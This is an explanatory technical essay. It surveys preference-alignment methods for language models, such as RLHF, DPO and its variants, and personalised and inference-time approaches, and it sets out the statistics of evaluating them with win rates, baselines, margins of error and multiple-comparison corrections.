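# Evaluating preference-alignment methods for language models on general and personalised data

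## Alignment methods and the preference data they use

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. Its first training, on a very large body of writing, makes it good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, which completes an unfinished sentence about the American president of 2006 with the right name and then runs on into unrelated facts and calendar entries. Developers therefore train such models further, partly to fit their answers to what people like. An alignment method is any procedure, used during training or when the model answers, that is meant to make people prefer the model's answers. (In AI safety, "alignment" has a wider meaning that also covers a system's goals.) Researchers call the model being aligned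 the policy. Alignment methods usually use preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one of which somebody has marked as better.

Researchers who propose a new method usually claim that the model wins more comparisons and that the method uses fewer resources. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, reported scores up to 6.4 points above those of DPO, an established method, on the 805 questions of the AlpacaEval 2 test, with a run time roughly 20% shorter and about 10% less memory. For preferences that vary, *Inference time LLM alignment in single and multidomain preference spectrum* (2024) presents a technique that has half the running cost of prompting and is twelve times as fast as retraining. The most ambitious claim is that a method aligns models better and with fewer resources on both general data, which pools the choices of many people, and personalised data, which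 records who made each choice.

Evidence that a method works on general preference data has to include a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge (a person or another model) prefers the model's answer to an opponent's. Win rates against different opponents are not directly comparable. Meng and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, while *MixDPO* (2026), a method for differing preferences, uses its own starting model, so equal percentages from the two would not mean equal quality. A fair comparison between methods also requires the same starting model and the same data. For personalised data, the evidence has to show whether each user prefers the answers meant for that user, which a general win rate does not measure. Methods can also require extra computation during training or for each answer, or extra effort from the user. In one test domain of *Inference-Time Personalized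 Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), the win rate was 41% with no questions to the user, 58% after one and 95% after about 49.

### From a preference pair to a reward

The running example is a prompt from Lambert in which someone is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Answer A warmly tells them that the stress is normal and suggests they do one quick practice run, pick the one or two points that matter most, and then rest. Answer B bluntly tells them that they'll be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A labeller reads both answers and chooses A.

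Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older family of methods, begins by turning many such choices into a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, r. Typically the reward model is a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects scores with choices:

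P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that a labeller picks A is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the labeller picked A, the loss for this pair is −log(0.73), or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31 and the correction would be larger.

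The formula assumes that every answer has one position on a single scale, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should usually prefer A to C. In their survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that labellers differ from one another, and that real choices are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) because a different quality of the answers decides each comparison.

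### Reinforcement learning and the KL limit

Once the reward model is trained, developers use it to train the policy, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a new answer to the panicking speaker, and the reward model scores it. PPO then raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that led to a better score than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one. It also clips each update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its previous value in one step. The policy now learns from its own answers, so answers A and B affect it only through the reward model.

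That is also where the danger lies. A reward model is a reliable guide only to answers that resemble the ones it saw in training, and a policy under pressure to score highly can wander off into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore limit the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. To calculate it, one draws answers from the policy, takes for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, and averages the results. The value is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they part. RLHF subtracts it from the reward:

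maximise: average reward − β × KL divergence

The number β controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the starting model. Suppose that A and B were the only possible answers, that the starting model gave A 40% and B 60%, and that A scored one point higher. The best policy under this objective multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 1, the probability of A rises to 64%, at a KL divergence of 0.12. With β = 0.1, it rises above 99.9%, at a KL divergence of 0.92.

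In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for limiting the policy's KL divergence: the limit keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Raheja and Pochhi note that without any limit, the best policy always returns the single highest-scoring answer, which ignores minority tastes. In comparisons, Rafailov and colleagues do not necessarily consider a slightly higher reward an improvement if the KL divergence is much higher.

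### Direct preference optimisation

The calculation with two answers also works in reverse. If a reward and a starting model determine the best policy, then a policy and a starting model determine the reward for which that policy would be best: β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the extra term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues used this to drop the separate reward model and train the policy on the pair itself. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss:

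loss = −log σ( β log [π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)] )

x is the prompt, A is the preferred answer and B is the rejected one. π(A|x) is the probability that the policy being trained gives A after x, and π₀(A|x) is the probability that the frozen starting model gives it. σ is the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry formula, and log is the natural logarithm. β has the same role as in RLHF, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

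At the first step the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the warm answer and halves that of the blunt one, with β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round have the greatest influence on each update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their summarisation test, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO won about 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 57%. DPO also did not need to generate text during training.

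DPO still has some of RLHF's weaknesses. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues show that RLHF relies on two approximations. The first is that scores for single answers can replace choices between pairs, and the second is that a reward model will judge new answers correctly. DPO avoids only the second. It also learns only from the answers in its data set, whereas PPO generates new ones during training.

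### Variants of DPO

Several later methods change the loss. In the table, a is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for A to the starting model's, b is the same for B, and m is the policy's average log probability per token of an answer. The KTO row follows *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), and the other formulas follow Meng and colleagues.

| Method | Feedback | Starting model in the loss? | Loss |
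|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairs | yes | −log σ(β(a − b)) |
| IPO | pairs | yes | (a − b − 1/(2τ))² |
| KTO | single answers, good or bad | yes | good: λ(1 − σ(β(a − z))); bad: λ(1 − σ(β(z − b))) |
| SimPO | pairs | no | −log σ(β(m(A) − m(B)) − γ) |
| ORPO | pairs | no | −m(A) − λ log σ(log odds(A) − log odds(B)) |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to address overfitting. If every label for a prompt favours A, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between a and b widens, with no point at which training should stop. IPO sets a target of 1/(2τ) for the gap and penalises deviations in either direction. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but provides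 little evidence of how often the problem arises in a large model.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) does not need paired answers. The warm answer enters training as one desirable example and the blunt answer as one undesirable example, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are enough. KTO draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses relative to a reference point. Its reference point, z, is an estimate of the KL divergence, and λ sets the weights of desirable and undesirable examples. Crudely increasing the probability of a desirable answer also raises z, so the loss hardly improves. For one model, Llama-7B, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples and still outperformed DPO. They argue that the best choice of loss depends on the setting.

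SimPO addresses a mismatch between DPO's implied reward and an answer's average log probability, which is roughly the quantity that guides generation. Among the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, Meng and colleagues found that almost half had a rejected answer with the higher average log probability. SimPO uses that average as its reward and requires the preferred answer's reward to exceed the rejected answer's by a margin, γ. Dividing by length also stops the model from gaining reward just by writing longer answers. However, the loss has no term that keeps the policy close to the starting model. Meng and colleagues still measured a fairly small KL divergence, which they attribute to a low learning rate and varied data, but they concede that the method could in principle produce a degenerate model with a low loss.

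Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference alignment in one training stage. The first term of its loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, and the second raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to those of the rejected one. An answer's odds are its per-token probability divided by one minus that probability.

### General and personalised preference data

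All these methods treat the labeller's choice as a fact about the answers, but two sensible people could prefer different answers about the presentation. Anna picks A because having her nerves acknowledged calms her, while Ben picks B because he finds reassurance a waste of a short evening.

General preference data pools labellers' choices without recording who made them. If 55 of 100 labellers prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put A ahead by 0.2, and the reward model gives these same scores for every user, including those who prefer B. It can agree with at most 55 of the 100 choices, however long it trains. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when the majority is slim and the starting model leans towards the minority's answer, the best policy under DPO can still favour the minority's answer. In this example, if the starting model gives A a probability of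 40% and β = 1, that policy gives A only 45%. KTO moves probability towards the majority's answer in such cases, provided that it weighs good and bad examples equally, but this doesn't help users who prefer B.

Personalised preference data labels each pair of answers with the user, real or simulated, who chose between them. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) adds a persona variable, such as earlier conversations or demographic details, to the usual triple of prompt, preferred answer and rejected answer. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the reward as r(x, y, u), where x is the prompt, y the answer and u the user. One answer can then score higher for one user and lower for another without contradiction. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof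 that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the different types of labeller behind a pooled data set, so the user labels have to be included from the start.

Xie and colleagues observe that an expert and a beginner may want different answers to the same question, and that one person's preferences change with the occasion. Each user also supplies very few choices, so some researchers group similar users. Others, as *T-POP* (2025) recounts, express each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, so that only the weights must be estimated from that person's choices. Developers can then train separate parameters for each user, or a single model that adapts to a description of the user in its prompt. In both cases, training ends before the user's preferences next change, an objection that *Amulet* (2025) raises against training-time methods in general.

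### Methods that act while the model answers

Inference-time methods leave the trained weights alone, or alter them by simple arithmetic, and steer each answer as the model produces it.

Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest, so Anna's choice of A affects the result only through the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed as well as or better than best-of-128 sampling in dialogue. They judged best-of-N sampling impractical because it requires generating N complete answers for every question.

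Reward-guided decoding chooses each token by adding a reward score to the model's probability, which can make Ben's answer more concise from the first sentence. *PAD* (2024), a personalised method of this type, slows the model down considerably, and its reward scores sometimes differed from GPT-4's judgements.

In-context personalisation puts examples of the user's preferences, such as Anna's choice between A and B, in the prompt. It requires no training, but Xie and colleagues note that the prompt has a maximum length and that a static profile adapts poorly when preferences change quickly.

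Logit adjustment compares the model's token scores with and without a note of the user's preferences, then shifts the original scores in the direction of the difference. *Amulet* rates the computational efficiency of one such method as acceptable, unlike that of inference-time methods in which the model criticises and revises its own drafts.

An alignment vector is the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of its starting model. Adding back as much of this difference as the user wants gives the twelvefold speed-up over retraining for each new mixture of preferences, but someone must still train the aligned models used to compute the vectors.

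## Calculating a win rate and its margin of error

To calculate a win rate, an evaluator gives the same prompts to the policy and to a baseline model, which serves as the fixed opponent, and a judge decides which answer to each prompt is better. The result estimates an average over the prompts, the answers that the two models produce and the judge's verdicts:

W = average over x, y and y₀ of P(judge prefers y to y₀, given x)

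x is a prompt, y is an answer from the policy and y₀ is an answer from the baseline. Suppose that x is the message from the person panicking about a presentation. The policy writes the warm answer A 60% of the time and the blunt answer B 40% of the time. The judge prefers A to the baseline's answer with probability 0.7, and B with probability 0.45. The prompt then contributes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60 to the average. An evaluator usually collects only one answer and one verdict per prompt, so the score for this prompt will be 1 or 0, and the estimated win rate is the mean of such scores over all n prompts.

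### Choices that change the number

A win rate depends on the mix of prompts in the test set. If a policy wins 60% of comparisons on requests for advice and 30% on programming questions, its win rate is 54% on a test set with four requests for advice to every programming question, and 36% if the proportions are reversed. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two models trained with SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B-Instruct won 30.8% of comparisons and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won 28.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, Mistral won 20.7% and Qwen won 59.0%. The two tests also use different versions of GPT-4 as the baseline, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the reversal comes from the prompts.

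Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, it always chooses the most probable one. If that made the policy in the example write A every time, the prompt's contribution would rise from 0.60 to 0.70 without further training. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, a set of true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75% and makes scores vary about five times as much from question to question.

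A win rate depends on how the evaluator counts ties. Suppose a policy wins 300 of 805 comparisons, loses 260 and ties 245. Its win rate is 52.5% if a tie counts as half a win, 53.6% if the evaluator discards ties, and 37.3% if only outright wins count. A judge can also express doubt without declaring a tie. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used the probability that the judge model assigned to each verdict as the score, so a close comparison might count as 0.55. When they let the judge declare ties instead, the order of the two answers influenced its verdicts more.

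### The case for win rates

Researchers also evaluate alignment methods by the share of held-out preference pairs that a model ranks correctly, or by the average score a reward model gives its answers. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that preference data alone supports neither measure. They call an evaluation grounded in the data if it meets two conditions.

The first condition, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt, the policy always gives one answer and the baseline always gives another. The evaluation's value must then be h(p), where p is the probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer and h is a strictly increasing function. Otherwise a policy could score well with an answer that people dislike.

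Prevalence-consistency, the other condition, requires the evaluation to weight each answer by how often the model gives it. If a policy behaves like one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its value must be 0.3 times the first model's value plus 0.7 times the second's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of baselines.

Together these conditions leave only one form of evaluation. Any policy is a mixture of policies that always give a single answer, and prompts and baselines break down in the same way. Prevalence-consistency therefore turns the evaluation into a weighted average of single comparisons, and preference-consistency sets the value of each comparison to h(p):

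value = average over x, y and y₀ of h(P(judge prefers y to y₀, given x))

With h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate.

Accuracy on fixed pairs violates prevalence-consistency. Suppose a policy gives the warm answer A a probability of 2% and the blunt answer B 1%, and gives the other 97% to a list of statistics about stage fright that nobody wants. It ranks A above B, as the labeller did, so its accuracy on this pair is perfect, but users will see A or B only 3% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath also cite evidence that such accuracy correlates only weakly with win rate. The DPO loss has the same weakness because it also uses fixed pairs. Training can lower the loss while moving probability towards bad answers absent from the data. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend using win rates rather than the loss to choose between versions of a model saved during training.

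Average reward accounts for how often the policy gives each answer, but it also requires assuming that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under that assumption, the policy's average reward minus the baseline's is a win rate in the general sense, with h(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). If real choices do not follow the model, no set of scores reproduces them, and a higher average reward may not mean that people prefer the answers.

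### What a win rate leaves out

The proof permits any increasing h, and the choice of h can reverse a ranking. For example, if one policy has a 0.6 chance of winning on every prompt, and another has a 0.95 chance on half the prompts and 0.2 on the rest, the first has the higher ordinary win rate, at 60% to 57.5%, but the second scores higher on the log-odds version, at 0.78 to 0.41. Both evaluations are grounded, so the choice between rewarding large advantages on some prompts and small advantages on all of them has to rest on something other than preference data.

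A win rate also leaves out how strongly the judge prefers an answer. If a user slightly prefers a policy's answers on six prompts out of ten and finds them harmful on the other four, the policy still wins 60% of comparisons. The probability p measures how reliably a judge picks one answer, so it doesn't capture how much the choice matters either. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had their judges distinguish clear wins from slight ones, but scored both as 1 when calculating win rates.

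A judge's choice between two answers may differ from the user's lasting interest. Anna may prefer the warm answer tonight, then decide after a poor presentation that she should have practised longer. A win rate based on tonight's choice cannot reflect her later view. Zhang and Ranganath's result does not conflict with this objection, because it concerns what evaluators can conclude from preference data alone. To measure lasting interest, evaluators would need other data, such as Anna's opinion a day later.

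### Baselines and cyclic preferences

A win rate against a baseline doesn't always show which of two models people would choose in a direct comparison. Suppose models C and D are each compared with the same baseline on 100 prompts, and on every prompt the judge can rank all three answers in a consistent order.

| Prompts | Judge's order, best first | C against baseline | D against baseline | C against D |
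|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | D, C, baseline | wins | wins | loses |
| 20 | C, baseline, D | wins | loses | wins |
| 40 | baseline, D, C | loses | loses | loses |
| All 100 | | 60% | 40% | 20% |

C has a win rate of 60% and D has 40%, yet D beats C on 80 of the 100 prompts. On those 80 prompts, C and D get the same result against the baseline, so comparing them with the baseline doesn't show which is better. The totals form a cycle: C beats the baseline, the baseline beats D, and D beats C. The individual verdicts in the table are consistent, and the cycle comes entirely from adding up different kinds of prompt.

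Leaderboards usually give each model one rating, which cannot represent a cycle. Some fit Bradley-Terry scores to whole models instead of single answers. Elo ratings (R), which come from chess, express the same relationship on another scale:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. For any three answers, the formula also determines the third win probability from the other two. As Zhang and Ranganath note, if one answer beats a second with probability 0.6 and the second beats a third with probability 0.7, the first must beat the third with a probability of about 0.78. For the cycle in the table, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put D first, the baseline second and C last. Under these scores, D would win 57% of its comparisons with the baseline, but it actually wins 40%.

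Individual judges can also be inconsistent, preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo judge models' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, showing each pair of answers in both orders. Across four sets of three models, GPT-4 Turbo gave such cyclic verdicts on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three models were of similar quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. The judges' sensitivity to answer order was part of the cause, but GPT-4 Turbo also gave some cyclic verdicts on prompts where order made no difference.

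With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, these cycles almost disappeared in the averages. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no case in which one model beat a second overall, the second beat a third and the third beat the first. The sizes of the preferences were less consistent. As a contestant, GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Bradley-Terry therefore implies that GPT-4 Turbo should also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

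Rankings also depended heavily on the baseline. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of them kept the same rank throughout. Some of this instability may be sampling error, since models with nearly equal win rates can easily swap places. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the results. With length control, this raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. The gain is modest, and the experiment covered only one set of prompts and two judges, both now several generations old.

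Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 22 baselines on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, using five judge models. They compared the ranking from each baseline with the ranking from comparing all possible pairs of models. Models in the middle of the ranking made the best baselines. The strongest model, o3, was one of the worst, because it beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts. The choice of baseline affected agreement with human rankings about as much as the choice of judge did. To evaluate a new training method against an existing one, they recommend comparing the two trained models directly, with one as the baseline. Comparing both with GPT-4 Turbo, as many papers on alignment methods do, gives only indirect evidence about which is better.

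### Margins of error and sample size

A test set contains only some of the prompts that users might write, and a different selection would have produced a different win rate. Miller treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger population and calculates the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value:

standard error = √(variance of the scores / n)

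95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 × standard error

If every score is 0 or 1, the variance is W(1 − W). For a win rate of 52% on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 805), or 1.76 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 48.5% to 55.5%. The policy could therefore be slightly worse than its opponent. Ties and fractional scores reduce the variance, so the evaluator should calculate it from the scores themselves. For the 300 wins, 260 losses and 245 ties above, the standard error is 1.47 points.

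Before running a test, an evaluator can work out how many prompts it needs. Miller's formula, applied to a single win rate, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / d²

d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. To distinguish a true win rate of 52% from 50%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.02², or about 4,900 prompts. Halving the difference quadruples the requirement.

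With 805 prompts, a test has 80% power only if the true win rate is about 55% or higher. If the true rate is 52%, the test has roughly a one in five chance of producing a significant result. Significant results will then overstate the difference, because the observed win rate must be about 53.5% or higher to count as significant.

Comparing two models through a third, the baseline, requires even more prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative if the two models get different verdicts against the baseline. To detect that one model does better on 55% of informative prompts, a test needs 617 of them. With o3 as the baseline, only 45% of prompts were informative, so the test would need 1,372 prompts. Even with the best baseline it would need 1,012, more than the 750 in Arena-Hard-v2.0. These figures assume a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction and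 needs fewer prompts than a two-sided test. For a typical baseline, accounting for how strongly the judge preferred each answer reduced the number of prompts needed from 1,143 to 930.

### Pairing by prompt

Two methods usually face the same prompts, and evaluators can use this to narrow the interval for the difference between them. Some prompts are easy for both methods, perhaps because the baseline answered them badly. If the evaluator subtracts one method's score from the other's on each prompt, the variation that they share cancels. The standard error of the difference is:

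√(SE_C² + SE_D² − 2 × r × SE_C × SE_D)

SE_C and SE_D are the standard errors of the two win rates, and r is the correlation between the methods' scores across prompts. Suppose method C wins 52% of comparisons with the baseline and method D wins 48%, on the same 805 prompts. Ignoring the pairing means setting r to zero, which gives a difference of 4 points with a margin of error of 4.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 3.5 points and the interval excludes zero.

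Miller recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever two models answer the same questions. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. Readers usually can't calculate the paired difference's standard error themselves, because it requires the score on every prompt and papers tend to print only averages. Pairing also doesn't solve the problem of indirect comparison. In the table above, it would give a precise estimate of C's 20-point lead over D against the baseline, even though D wins most of the direct comparisons.

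### Prompts, answers, judges and training runs

The choice of prompts is only one source of variation.

| Source | What could have been different | How to reduce its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | the selection of prompts in the test | use more prompts, and pair the scores |
| Sampling | the answer that a model gives to a prompt | draw several answers per prompt and average their scores |
| Judge | the verdict on a pair of answers | collect repeated verdicts, or use several judges |
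| Training seed | the model that training produces | train several models with different random seeds |

If the evaluator trains S models with a method, gives each the same n prompts and draws K answers per prompt with one verdict each, the variance of the method's average win rate is approximately:

seed variance / S + prompt variance / n + (sampling variance + judge variance) / (S × n × K)

Drawing more answers per question reduces only the last term. In one of Miller's examples, where scores are 0 or 1 and question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question lower the total variance of one model's score by a third, and four lower it by half. No number of answers could lower it by more than two thirds, because the variation between questions remains.

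Several answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence, so the evaluator has to average them before calculating the standard error. Related prompts cause a similar problem. Miller found that on one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one calculated without grouping the questions by passage.

An evaluator can measure sampling noise by generating new answers to the same prompts and seeing how much the score changes. Having one judge repeat its verdicts shows how much they vary at random. It does not show the judge's consistent biases, which affect every repetition and cannot be removed by adding prompts.

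Papers on alignment methods often leave out the variation between training runs, even though their claims are about the method rather than a single trained model. Random choices during training, such as the order of the examples, give each run a slightly different result. Suppose that win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that the researchers trained one model with each method. Including this variation widens the margin on their 4-point difference from 3.5 points after pairing to 5.4 points, so the difference is no longer significant. Testing both models on more prompts would not reduce the variation that comes from training. Zhang and Ranganath recommend several seeds for methods that optimise win rate directly, such as RLHF, because their success depends heavily on how well the optimisation goes.

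Published margins may therefore be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error for the 52% win rate above were too small by that much, the margin would be between 5.8 and 8.6 points instead of 3.5. Comparing two sets of answers from the same model is a useful check, since any difference between them must be noise.

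### Correcting for multiple comparisons

A 5% limit on false positives applies to a single test. If researchers try 20 variants of a method that are exactly as good as the baseline, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each variant is tested on 805 prompts, the best of the 20 would have an expected win rate of about 53.3% through luck alone. Using the same prompts for every variant makes the results more alike and reduces this effect, but does not eliminate it.

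The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the limit for each is 0.25%, so a variant would need a win rate of about 55.3% on 805 prompts instead of 53.5%. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It ranks the tests by p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference. The researcher compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 20, the next with 5% divided by 19, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Researchers who are screening many variants and can tolerate some errors may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the differences they report.

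A correction for multiple tests must count every variant the researchers tried, including those they left out of the paper. Alternatively, they can choose the best variant on one set of prompts and measure its win rate on another. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, performs paired and grouped comparisons and corrects for multiple tests, using only statistical methods that are decades old.

### Scores of 9.18 and 9.10 on MT-Bench

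Sun and colleagues report some results with margins of error and some without. Their method, γ-PO, adjusts the target margin between the preferred and rejected answers in DPO or SimPO, making it larger for pairs with a clear difference in reward and smaller for doubtful pairs. They tested both versions, γ-DPO and γ-SimPO, on four starting models.

On AlpacaEval 2, γ-SimPO had a higher win rate than SimPO for every starting model. For Qwen2.5 the rates were 34.3% and 28.2%, with standard errors of about 1.4 points, so the 6.1-point difference exceeds its margin of 3.9 even without pairing. For Mistral the rates were 33.0% and 30.8%, and the 2.2-point difference is significant only if the two models' scores have a correlation above roughly 0.67, which Sun and colleagues do not report. Their graph for Gemma 2 shows the best scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard when τ, a setting of γ-PO, equals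 20, the value used in their final configuration. If they chose it because of those scores, part of the advantage for Gemma 2 may come from selection.

The MT-Bench results have no margins of error. MT-Bench consists of 80 multi-turn conversations, which GPT-4 grades. The figures appear to be average grades out of 10, although the caption calls them win rates. Sun and colleagues rank γ-SimPO first of 11 methods at 9.18 and γ-DPO second at 9.10. DPO and another of its variants tie for third at 9.05.

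| Starting model | γ-SimPO | γ-DPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.1 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| Average | 9.18 | 9.10 | 9.05 |

The second decimal place in the averages is misleading. Each of the 11 averages is the mean of four scores that were already rounded to one decimal place, so it could be off by as much as 0.05. γ-SimPO leads γ-DPO by 0.075 before the averages are rounded, and rounding errors in opposite directions could account for that whole lead.

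The lead also depends on one starting model, Mistral. γ-SimPO is 0.3 ahead for Mistral and 0.1 ahead for Llama, level for Qwen and 0.1 behind for Gemma. Treating the four differences as a small sample gives a 95% interval for the mean difference from about −0.20 to 0.35. γ-DPO scored below DPO for Mistral, and another method scored above γ-SimPO for Gemma, contrary to Sun and colleagues' claim that both of their methods consistently outperform the baselines across all models.

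The number of conversations also limits the precision of the comparison. If we assume that the difference between two methods' grades has a standard deviation of 1 point across conversations, 80 conversations would give a margin of error of 0.22 points for a single starting model. Averaging over four starting models could at best halve this margin to 0.11 points, and would reduce it by less than that because all four answered the same 80 prompts. Detecting a difference of 0.075 points with 80% power would take about 1,400 conversations for one starting model, before any correction for comparing the 55 possible pairs among 11 methods.

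## Choosing test sets for general preferences

A test's prompts and judge determine what it measures, while its margin of error describes only how precise the measurement is. Researchers test general preferences in three main ways. They check whether a model ranks held-out preference pairs as the labellers did, have a judge model compare answers to a fixed list of prompts, or let members of the public vote on answers to their own questions.

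### Held-out preference pairs

Rafailov and colleagues used two well-known collections to train and test DPO. Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dates from 2022 and has about 170,000 conversations. Each ends with two answers from a language model and records which one a crowdworker preferred. Some crowdworkers asked for help, and others tried to provoke harmful answers. Reddit TL;DR, from 2020, contains about 65,000 choices between two summaries of the same forum post. It also identifies who made each choice, so researchers can split the data by labeller.

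For UltraFeedback, released in 2023, four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4, rather than human labellers, scored the answers on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Its reported size varies between papers because researchers count different things. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, count 64,000 preference pairs in the version they use for training. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, count 250,000 conversations and more than a million GPT-4 judgements.

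The usual score on such data is the share of pairs ranked correctly, which requires no baseline and no new judgements. It is a useful check on a reward model before anyone uses that model to train a policy, but Zhang and Ranganath argue that it is not a sound measure of the policy itself. Researchers can still use the prompts without the old answers, as Rafailov and colleagues did with the TL;DR posts in their summarisation test.

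All three collections contain answers from models that are now years old, so they don't test whether a reward model can detect the mistakes of current language models. High accuracy on UltraFeedback also means agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

### Fixed prompts with a model as judge

| Test | Prompts | Official baseline | Official judge | Score | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
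| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions from five data sets | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | length-controlled win rate | version 2, 2024 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 hard prompts and 250 for creative writing, from Chatbot Arena | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | win rate, with optional control for style | v2.0, 2025 |
| MT-Bench | 80 conversations with 160 questions, written for the test | none | GPT-4 | average grade from 1 to 10 | original, 2023 |
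| WildBench | 1,024 tasks from logs of real conversations | three models of different strengths | GPT-4 Turbo | average strength of preference, and a grade from 1 to 10 | original, 2024 |

AlpacaEval 2 is a good fit for claims about how well models handle short, everyday requests. Its main score adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. The test set has few difficult technical problems and no follow-up questions.

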